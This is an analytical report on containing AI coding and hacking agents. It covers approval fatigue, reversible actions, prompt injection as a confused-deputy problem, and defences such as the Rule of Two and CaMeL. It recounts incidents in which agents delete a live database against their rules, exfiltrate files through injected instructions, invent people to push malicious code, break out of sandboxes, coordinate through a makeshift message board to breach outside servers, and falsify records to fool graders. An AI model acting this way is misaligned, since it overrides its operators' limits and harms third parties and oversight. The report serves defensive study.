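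The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue. The testers also caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely turned down over taste rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that users read the plans. The shop might make better use of its engineer's attention by asking for one decision about how the agent will fix the payment code than by asking for 80 decisions about commands.

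Experienced users tend to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. New users interrupt about 5% of work steps and experienced users 9%, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. The same report says that some form of human oversight covers 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. When the classifier handles approvals, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. A fault the classifier misses may therefore have longer to spread before a person looks. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

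### Time to detect and time to damage

The shop can prevent lasting damage only if it notices a fault and responds before the damage becomes permanent. Some damage builds up gradually. An agent that issues a wrong $40 refund every two seconds costs the shop $1,200 if someone stops it after a minute and $72,000 after an hour. A cap on total refunds across all copies of the agent would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the fault.

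The shop must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, because the agent may not follow a message telling it to stop. The shop can shut down the program that runs the agent or cancel the agent's credentials. Either works whatever the agent does, but may leave a job half finished. For example, if the agent had converted only half the price list from dollars to cents, somebody would have to work out which prices were converted.

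When an action does damage instantly, faster detection helps only if the check comes before the action. The alternative is to delay when the damage becomes permanent, and how long a delay is possible depends on the action.

A reversible action can be undone, as when an engineer restores the old version of an edited file. A compensable action can't be undone, but a later action can make up for most of the harm, as when a shop refunds a customer it charged twice. An irreversible action can't be undone or compensated for in this way. Vanlightly's example is an email that the wrong person has already read.

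A company can use these categories to decide where to put its checks. Claude Code, for example, lets the agent edit files inside the project without running the classifier, because the user can review those changes later through version control, which keeps the old versions.

An action can change category as time passes. Once the shop has overwritten its last good backup, the deletion of the duplicate charges is at best compensable, and only if the staff can rebuild the records from bank statements. Errors also spread to other systems. If a wrong price has gone into 400 invoices, correcting the price list does not fix them.

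### Ways to make an action reversible

Companies can make more actions reversible by building in a delay or keeping copies. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes two kinds of delay at Railway, which hosts applications and databases.

One way to catch a fault in time is staging, as in the Kairos system. The customer sees a list of the proposed changes and decides whether to apply them. This leaves plenty of time for a check, but a tired reviewer can approve a list of changes as carelessly as a permission request.

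The other is delayed commitment, in which the system accepts an action immediately but waits before making it permanent. When a customer deletes a project on Railway's website, the data remains recoverable for 48 hours. This requires no approval, but it only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose the shop takes 24 hours on average to notice a bad deletion, with the same chance of noticing in each hour that it hasn't already. Then it has an 86% chance of noticing within 48 hours and a 99.9% chance within a week.

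Delaying a deletion for longer does little harm, because the company only has to store the data for a little more time. But even an hour may be too long to delay a payment to a supplier or an answer to a customer.

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. If the shop takes one every night, restoring it loses half a day of orders on average. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* also describes point-in-time recovery, which continuously saves a log of changes to the database. The shop can then create a new copy of the database as it stood at any moment within a set period, such as just before the deletion. The guide warns that a backup nobody has restored is "unverified" and recommends practicing a restore.

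A rollback returns a system to a saved state and discards every change made since, good or bad. Replit's rollback, for instance, also removes the user's own edits since the last checkpoint. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more good work a rollback destroys, even when it recovers all the old data.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

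The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when a credential failed. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to the copy, but the volume held the live database. It used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the company's account. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

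The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a model can produce such text without having consulted the rules before it acted. Crane also recounts an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands.

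Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had finished early in that time. Only a check before the action or a delay after it could have helped. Railway already had such a delay for deletions made on its website, which took 48 hours to become permanent. But the agent had used an older API that deleted volumes immediately.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars that the system had no record of. Railway later restored the lost data from "disaster backups". It keeps these at another site in case of events such as a hardware failure, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that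 deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery.

Recovery thus depended on a copy that the deletion had not reached, which PocketOS had not arranged and Crane evidently did not know about. The accounts differ on how much PocketOS was to blame for the powerful token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious. Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface also. An agent with the same token could still take a customer's system offline, but the customer would have two days to get the data back.

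The disaster backups don't cover every kind of deletion. In a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer asked for the same recovery after losing data inside a database. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because the agent at PocketOS had deleted the whole volume, which Railway has safeguards against.

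Other companies have recovered less. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work on a finished season.

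## Harm done inside the boundary

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had a token that permitted the deletion, so it never broke through a boundary. Any contained agent can do harm in the same way, by using the permissions it has, even when the boundary works as its designers intended.

Stricter permissions remove some of these opportunities for harm, but a useful agent always has some, because other people have to use its work. The shop's agent writes code that goes into the payment system. If the shop also lets it answer customers and advise the manager on suppliers, its messages reach strangers and its advice affects whom the shop pays.

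### The confused deputy

Security engineers have known a version of this problem since the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

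A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its own authority for that person's purposes. The compiler Hardy described had authority from Tymshare to write statistics and from the user to write output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using.

Hardy found that the obvious fixes failed. The compiler could have refused to write users' output in its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could have checked for the billing file's name and refused to write to it, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the compiler would have needed an update whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, and soon found that some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Each new permission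 opened security holes in existing programs, and each new restriction stopped some of them from working.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't hand one over.

Prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Suppose a customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund somebody else's order. The customer cannot issue refunds, but the agent can, and if it obeys, the payment system receives a valid request from the shop's own agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. A blog post from the security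 company Semgrep, *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), predicts that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates".

An agent is also easier to confuse than a compiler. Tymshare's compiler could only treat the user's text as a file name, whereas a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in a single stream of tokens. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one part of that stream while safely applying them to another. Hardy's capabilities are therefore not enough by themselves. If the agent holds one capability to read customer records and another to send email, a planted instruction can lead it to use both.

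### Three cases

Claude Cowork's network filter allows connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload the user's other files to a stranger's account on that service. The filter let the files through because the service was on its list of permitted addresses. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" and yet the data was exfiltrated.

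Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but it now thinks of each entry as granting the agent every function available at that address. To fix the flaw, it made the filter reject any request to the service that lacks the credential issued for the user's own session. The filter has to do this from inside the virtual machine, because on Anthropic's servers a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer.

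Claude also took only permitted actions in the exercise where it sent out a user's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague an email that looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The colleague ran the prompt, which made the colleague a confused deputy as well. Anthropic's safeguards inside the model rely on what the user wants, so an instruction from the user did not look suspicious. The company says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. When the researcher shared the prompt in the company's chat system, somebody pointed out that some internal agents read the chat and might follow the prompt too.

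Agents can also misuse their permissions when nobody is trying to deceive them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* records a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

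In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the challenge, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Faulty prompts had led some agents to conclude that the challenge had no solution within its intended limits, but others exceeded those limits even though they had the information they needed. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real. The figures also don't reliably show how often agents would do this in other settings, because most of the actions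 were part of one sustained effort and some agents reused accounts left by earlier agents.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. Such a monitor might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

### Was the authority too wide?

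A defender of containment can reply that the operators drew these boundaries badly. Cowork did not need to upload files to strangers' accounts, and Claude Code did not need the employee's credentials. AISI's agents needed to download tools but not to write to maintainers. Tighter limits would have prevented all three kinds of harm. AISI now plans finer controls on network access in these tests and says it will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

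The reply is right about these cases, but excess authority is much easier to recognise after an incident. People who approve an address can easily overlook how much the service there can do, and that changes whenever the service does. Hardy's 14 "ands" and "ors" came from people trying to distinguish necessary from excess authority for files alone.

Even permissions that fit the task exactly would allow some of the harm. If AISI had asked its agent to fix a bug in that open-source project, the agent would have needed the same permission it misused, which was to propose code and discuss it with the maintainer. With that permission, it could still have proposed malicious code.

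### The Rule of Two

Parkinson and colleagues' permission budget does not allow an agent to combine contact with untrusted material, access to sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate outside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes essentially the same restriction for agents in general. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these three in any session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs human approval or some other reliable check on what it does.

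In Meta's example, an agent that manages a user's email receives a spam message with instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the sender. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft.

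An agent can also change its combination partway through a task. The shop's agent could look up the bank's error codes on the open internet, then permanently lose its outside connection before gaining access to customer records. A planted instruction it picked up online might still corrupt its work, but could not make it send the records out.

The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is, but the designers have to classify everything correctly. Before the Cowork report, they might not have counted a connection to Anthropic's own service as a way to communicate with outsiders. In the employee exercise, they would probably have classed the prompt as trusted because it came from the user. The agents in AISI's tests had open internet access but apparently no private data, so they may have complied with the rule throughout.

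Meta says the rule is not enough to protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, an agent that reads nothing untrusted can still delete the wrong database. Meta also says a design can follow the rule and still fail if users confirm warnings without reading them.

### Tracking where data came from

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, while CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data. The idea is closely related to Hardy's confused deputy problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, had already formally related freedom from such attacks to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted data should not influence trusted actions.

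CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which splits the agent into two models. A privileged model can use tools but reads only the user's request. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages but has no tools, so it cannot act on an instruction planted in that material.

Willison credits the DeepMind researchers with finding a weakness in this separation. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction planted in the email could make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the reminder to the attacker without ever reading the instruction.

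CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes a short program: fetch the last email, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
3. An interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, tags the address as untrusted because it came from an email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, such as allowing email only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

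The tags record where each value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are labels on data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which were references that programs used to open files. A planted instruction can change the address, but it can't add a step to the program or remove the tag.

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. A company could require, for example, that the agent always get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the program breaks the rule, the privileged model receives a description of the violation and tries again.

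CaMeL would probably have prevented the Cowork upload, because a program written before Claude read the file would not have included the upload. The employee exercise is a harder case because the harmful step was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts. Only a policy against sending credentials out would have stopped that step.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that the tracking in CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect ways one value can depend on another. Whether a policy stops a program can also reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. The bill in Lampson's example leaked information in much the same way.

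### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's policies can block a lot of legitimate work. Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do routine jobs while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with its policies off and 38% with them on. In the attacked runs that finished, the policies stopped every attack. The percentages are rough because the test had only 16 tasks, each repeated three times, but a second model also fell to 38% with the policies on.

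Dividing the agent in two lowers its success rate even with the policies off. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models this way on industrial maintenance tasks, in a system where one agent delegates work to four others. When every agent ran CaMeL, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

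Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL has to write its plan before it reads anything. If it then finds something unexpected, it can follow only the branches it prepared, whereas an ordinary agent could add a step. This would be a serious handicap for the shop's agent, which starts work without knowing what causes the double charges. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences cannot support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

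Small models do worse with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 downloadable models, most of them small. CaMeL cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks they completed from 59.4% to 24.9%, and the share of attacks that succeeded from 16.7% to 0.14% (20 of 13,935). It also used more than three times as many tokens as running without a defence, partly because the models kept writing programs that would not run.

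The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could no longer add actions to the plan, but a fake button on a web page could still steer the agent into a branch that served them.

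CaMeL prevents fewer task completions with stronger models, but those models may also need its protection less. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though they warn that attackers who adapt to the model might do better. A company that cares about its average loss might reasonably decide that CaMeL is not worth giving up a large share of completed tasks. Planning for the worst case gives a company more reason to use it, because CaMeL's limits on the agent's plan do not depend on how well the model resists attacks.

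### When the content is the harm

Rules about where data comes from cannot make some tasks safe without blocking them. If the shop asks its agent to find a supplier's bank details on the supplier's website and send $50, untrusted data has to determine where the money goes, so a policy that forbids this makes the task impossible.

Garby and colleagues built an agent that allows exceptions. Before it reads anything untrusted, its planning model can approve using a particular piece of untrusted data for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

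When the researchers removed the exceptions, they blocked this attack but also made the legitimate task impossible. The user had told the agent to pay whatever the file said, so both payments followed the same permitted route. The same case defeated CaMeL, whose designers had excluded such cases from the attacks they meant to stop. Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of this kind of defence, because recognising the attack requires judging what the text means.

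Xu and colleagues designed a stricter system with a similar limit. Before the agent reads any outside material, the system fixes every action that changes something. It also rejects any recipient, amount or destination that the user did not state, unless the user confirms it. No attack in the main test succeeded, and the models completed 28.1% of the ordinary tasks. But the system does not restrict the text of a message, and it does not defend against an attack that only tries to put a particular sentence into the agent's final answer.

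An agent could do a lot of harm with a single sentence. Suppose a customer asks whether a toy is safe for a two-year-old, and the agent says yes although the toy has small parts. The agent may simply be wrong, or an attacker may have planted false information in a product review. An access rule would allow this answer just as it would a correct one, because the agent is answering the right customer about the right product, through the channel the shop gave it.

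The shop can turn some questions of content into facts that a program can check. It can require an invoice to match an existing order and a bank account already on file, as careful companies do when employees handle payments. It can also restrict safety answers to text that an expert has approved, but then it gets less benefit from having an agent write them. No such list of facts is enough to determine whether a patch or a piece of business advice is good.

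Damage is also harder to limit when it comes from harmful content. A program can stop refunds once they total $1,000. It can also stop an agent after 50 emails, but the harm from each email depends on who reads it and what they do next. The shop can reduce the number of people the agent reaches, or delay its messages so that someone can read them first. Beyond that, it has to rely on somebody noticing that the content is wrong. In AISI's tests, a maintainer noticed the malicious code and rejected it, but the maintainer was a stranger outside the institute's boundary, and AISI had not arranged for anyone to make that check.

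## Agents that search for gaps in the boundary

The expected-loss formula multiplies the number of tasks by a fault rate, so it treats faults as accidents. An agent that goes wrong at random will rarely find a well-hidden gap in its boundary. But an agent that needs something on the other side may keep trying different ways through until one works. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI kept trying for weeks and broke into another company's servers.

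### Random error, systematic error and search

Suppose the shop asks its agent 100 times to copy the previous day's refunds from the bank's file into a spreadsheet. If the agent puts a few refunds in the wrong column, and a different few each time, the error is random, and running the job again will usually fix it. If the agent always swaps the day and month in the bank's dates, so that 3 April becomes 4 March, the error is systematic. Comparing the runs won't help because all 100 will contain the same wrong date, but a test written for this mistake will catch it every time.

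Now suppose the bank's file is missing. The agent might look for a copy in the backups, then try a colleague's account, then look for a way into the bank's website. Its actions may differ from run to run, as they do with random error, but this is a directed search. The actions all serve the same goal, and when one is blocked, the agent tries another.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently AI models fail. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The total error is the square of the bias plus the variance. The share that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence, is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors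 are pure scatter.

On coding tasks, they scored each run by which automatic tests the agent's code passed. If the agent passes a test in one run out of ten, the error is 0.9, of which 0.81 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, so the incoherence is 10%. If it passes in nine runs out of ten, the error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so the incoherence is 90%.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. The pattern also appeared when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger ones failed more consistently on easy questions and more erratically on the hardest, though the second effect was less clear. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to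 resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

That would favour containment, which copes well with accidents. But the models in the study date from 2025, and the main tests had clear right answers, which the researchers believe the models had been trained to produce. They worry that consistent errors would dominate where training rewards something other than what the developer wants.

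The measure also depends only on results. If 10,000 agents all search for a gap and one finds it, the incoherence of the outcome is 99.99%, because nearly every run ends without a breach, even though all 10,000 agents were doing the same thing. An agent that passes a coding test by stealing the answer also counts as having made no error.

### How attempts add up

If each attempt has a chance q of finding a gap, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

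1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If q is one in 10,000, an agent that makes 100 attempts finds the gap about 1% of the time. If 1,200 agents make 100 attempts each, they find it 12 times on average, and the chance that none of them does is about six in a million. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured q for a real boundary.

About 12 of the agents get through if they work alone, but all 1,200 can if they tell one another what they find. Sharing matters even more when getting out takes several steps, each requiring a separate discovery. The table shows the chance that at least one agent gets out if each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of completing the next step.

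| Steps needed | One agent | 1,200 agents working alone | 1,200 agents sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Two | 0.005% | 6% | 99.99% |
| Three | 0.00002% | 0.02% | 99.9% |

Engineers put several layers around an agent to multiply the difficulty of escaping. This works when the agent has to start from nothing, but agents that can build on one another's progress get past the layers one at a time, and a third layer hardly slows them down.

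Real agents could do better or worse than this. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so most of the 120,000 attempts may be repeats. But an agent can also learn from a failed attempt, which makes the next more likely to succeed. If the boundary has no gap that the agents are able to find, q is zero and more attempts won't help. But nobody can tell whether a large system has such a gap, as Anderson pointed out about the computers of 1972.

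An agent can search for gaps in the boundary just by continuing to work on its task after the permitted methods fail, even if it has no hostile motive.

### The package service at OpenAI

In mid-2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. One of its tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the boundary around these tests. Each agent ran in its own container with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that fetched it from the internet for them. The service was a copy of a commercial product called Artifactory, and the gaps in the boundary were there.

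The trouble began during training on office work. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it had no way to open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After trying other approaches at length, the agent attacked the package service to try to reach the documents through it. The attack failed but left a file in the service. On 12 May an agent that lacked a different file left a note there asking others to upload it.

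More agents found such notes and began to answer them, and the service became a message board. The agents could do this without exploiting a flaw, because they shared a login that allowed them to write to the service. By 26 May, agents had used what they read on the board to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI began training an experimental model meant to be highly persistent on 11 June. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test exploited another unknown flaw and made themselves administrators of the package service. By 4 July they were using it so heavily that it stopped working. The next day, responders discovered the intrusion, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service with the known flaw blocked and the shared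 login removed. The rebuild also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service. Later that day they found a new way to leave messages for one another. On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes and took control of the virtual machines around them. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent connected through the package service instead.

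On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. They belonged to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and several flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its servers. The agents took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running commands on a single server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account at another company.

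### Why the agents kept going

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on the persistent research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

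The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that reasoned longer were also more likely to join the board.

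Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without attacking the program. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to deceive the grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

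Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. One stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR examined, their stated aim was always to fool the automatic grader rather than people.

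The model searched for gaps partly because of its training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and that some were rewarded for it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process scored this as a success. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error dominates in cases like this, where training rewards something the developer did not want.

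METR's counts are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that its judgment was often poor and could not rule out that it had misled them. The records were also not wholly reliable, because agents had inserted false tool output into at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read.

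### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI got its first warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and the improvised message board, but the on-call staff let the test continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also recounts.

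OpenAI therefore had a record of the activity, people looking at it, and two weeks to act before the attack on Hugging Face. It seems to have had no rule that messages between supposedly isolated agents were a reason to stop a test.

The 5 July response went further, but it treated the incident as a break-in at one service and repaired that service. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. The repair, which lasted about two days, closed one gap but left the agents connected to a large piece of software that had others.

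The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the service. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents had become administrators of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets. On the same day, agents running on a different research model built on the progress of earlier agents that had already stopped running. They found material those agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials.

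By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. Hugging Face had announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Willison points out that this was how OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

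OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the estimate is the company's own and was made with hindsight. The alert might still have come after agents had reached the internet, and staff would have had to act on it, which they did not do on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

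A dependable stop would greatly change the arithmetic of a search, because every attempt would then risk ending it. Suppose each attempt has a chance q of finding the gap and a chance c of setting off an alarm that stops all the agents. If they go on until one or the other happens, they find the gap first with a probability of about

q / (q + c)

With q at one in 10,000 and c at only one in 100, the agents' chance of success is about 1%, however many agents there are. If staff let the agents carry on after each alarm, c is effectively zero and the agents almost always succeed. But stopping every agent over a false alarm is very disruptive, and much of the permitted activity in a test of hacking skill looks suspicious.

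### The open connection at Anthropic

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In these incidents, which involved six runs, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

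An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. In each one, Claude was given a fictional story and the task of breaking into a machine and retrieving a flag. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude found no unknown flaw in the boundary and did not need one to reach the internet.

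The three incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database of customers' or other live records | Recognised in every run that the system was real; carried on |
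| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a security company's credentials to get into its systems | Considered that this might be the real internet, then concluded that it was a simulation; carried on |
| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real; stopped |

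In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then took several details as proof that it was in a simulation, including that the computers gave the year as 2026. Publishing the package required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one.

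The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, combines different kinds of events rather than counting one kind of rare accident. The four Opus 4.7 runs came from the same exercise, and in each the model made the same mistake about the same company's name, which is a systematic error. Mythos 5 conducted a directed search for a way to get an email address. The research model began looking elsewhere only after it could no longer reach its assigned target.

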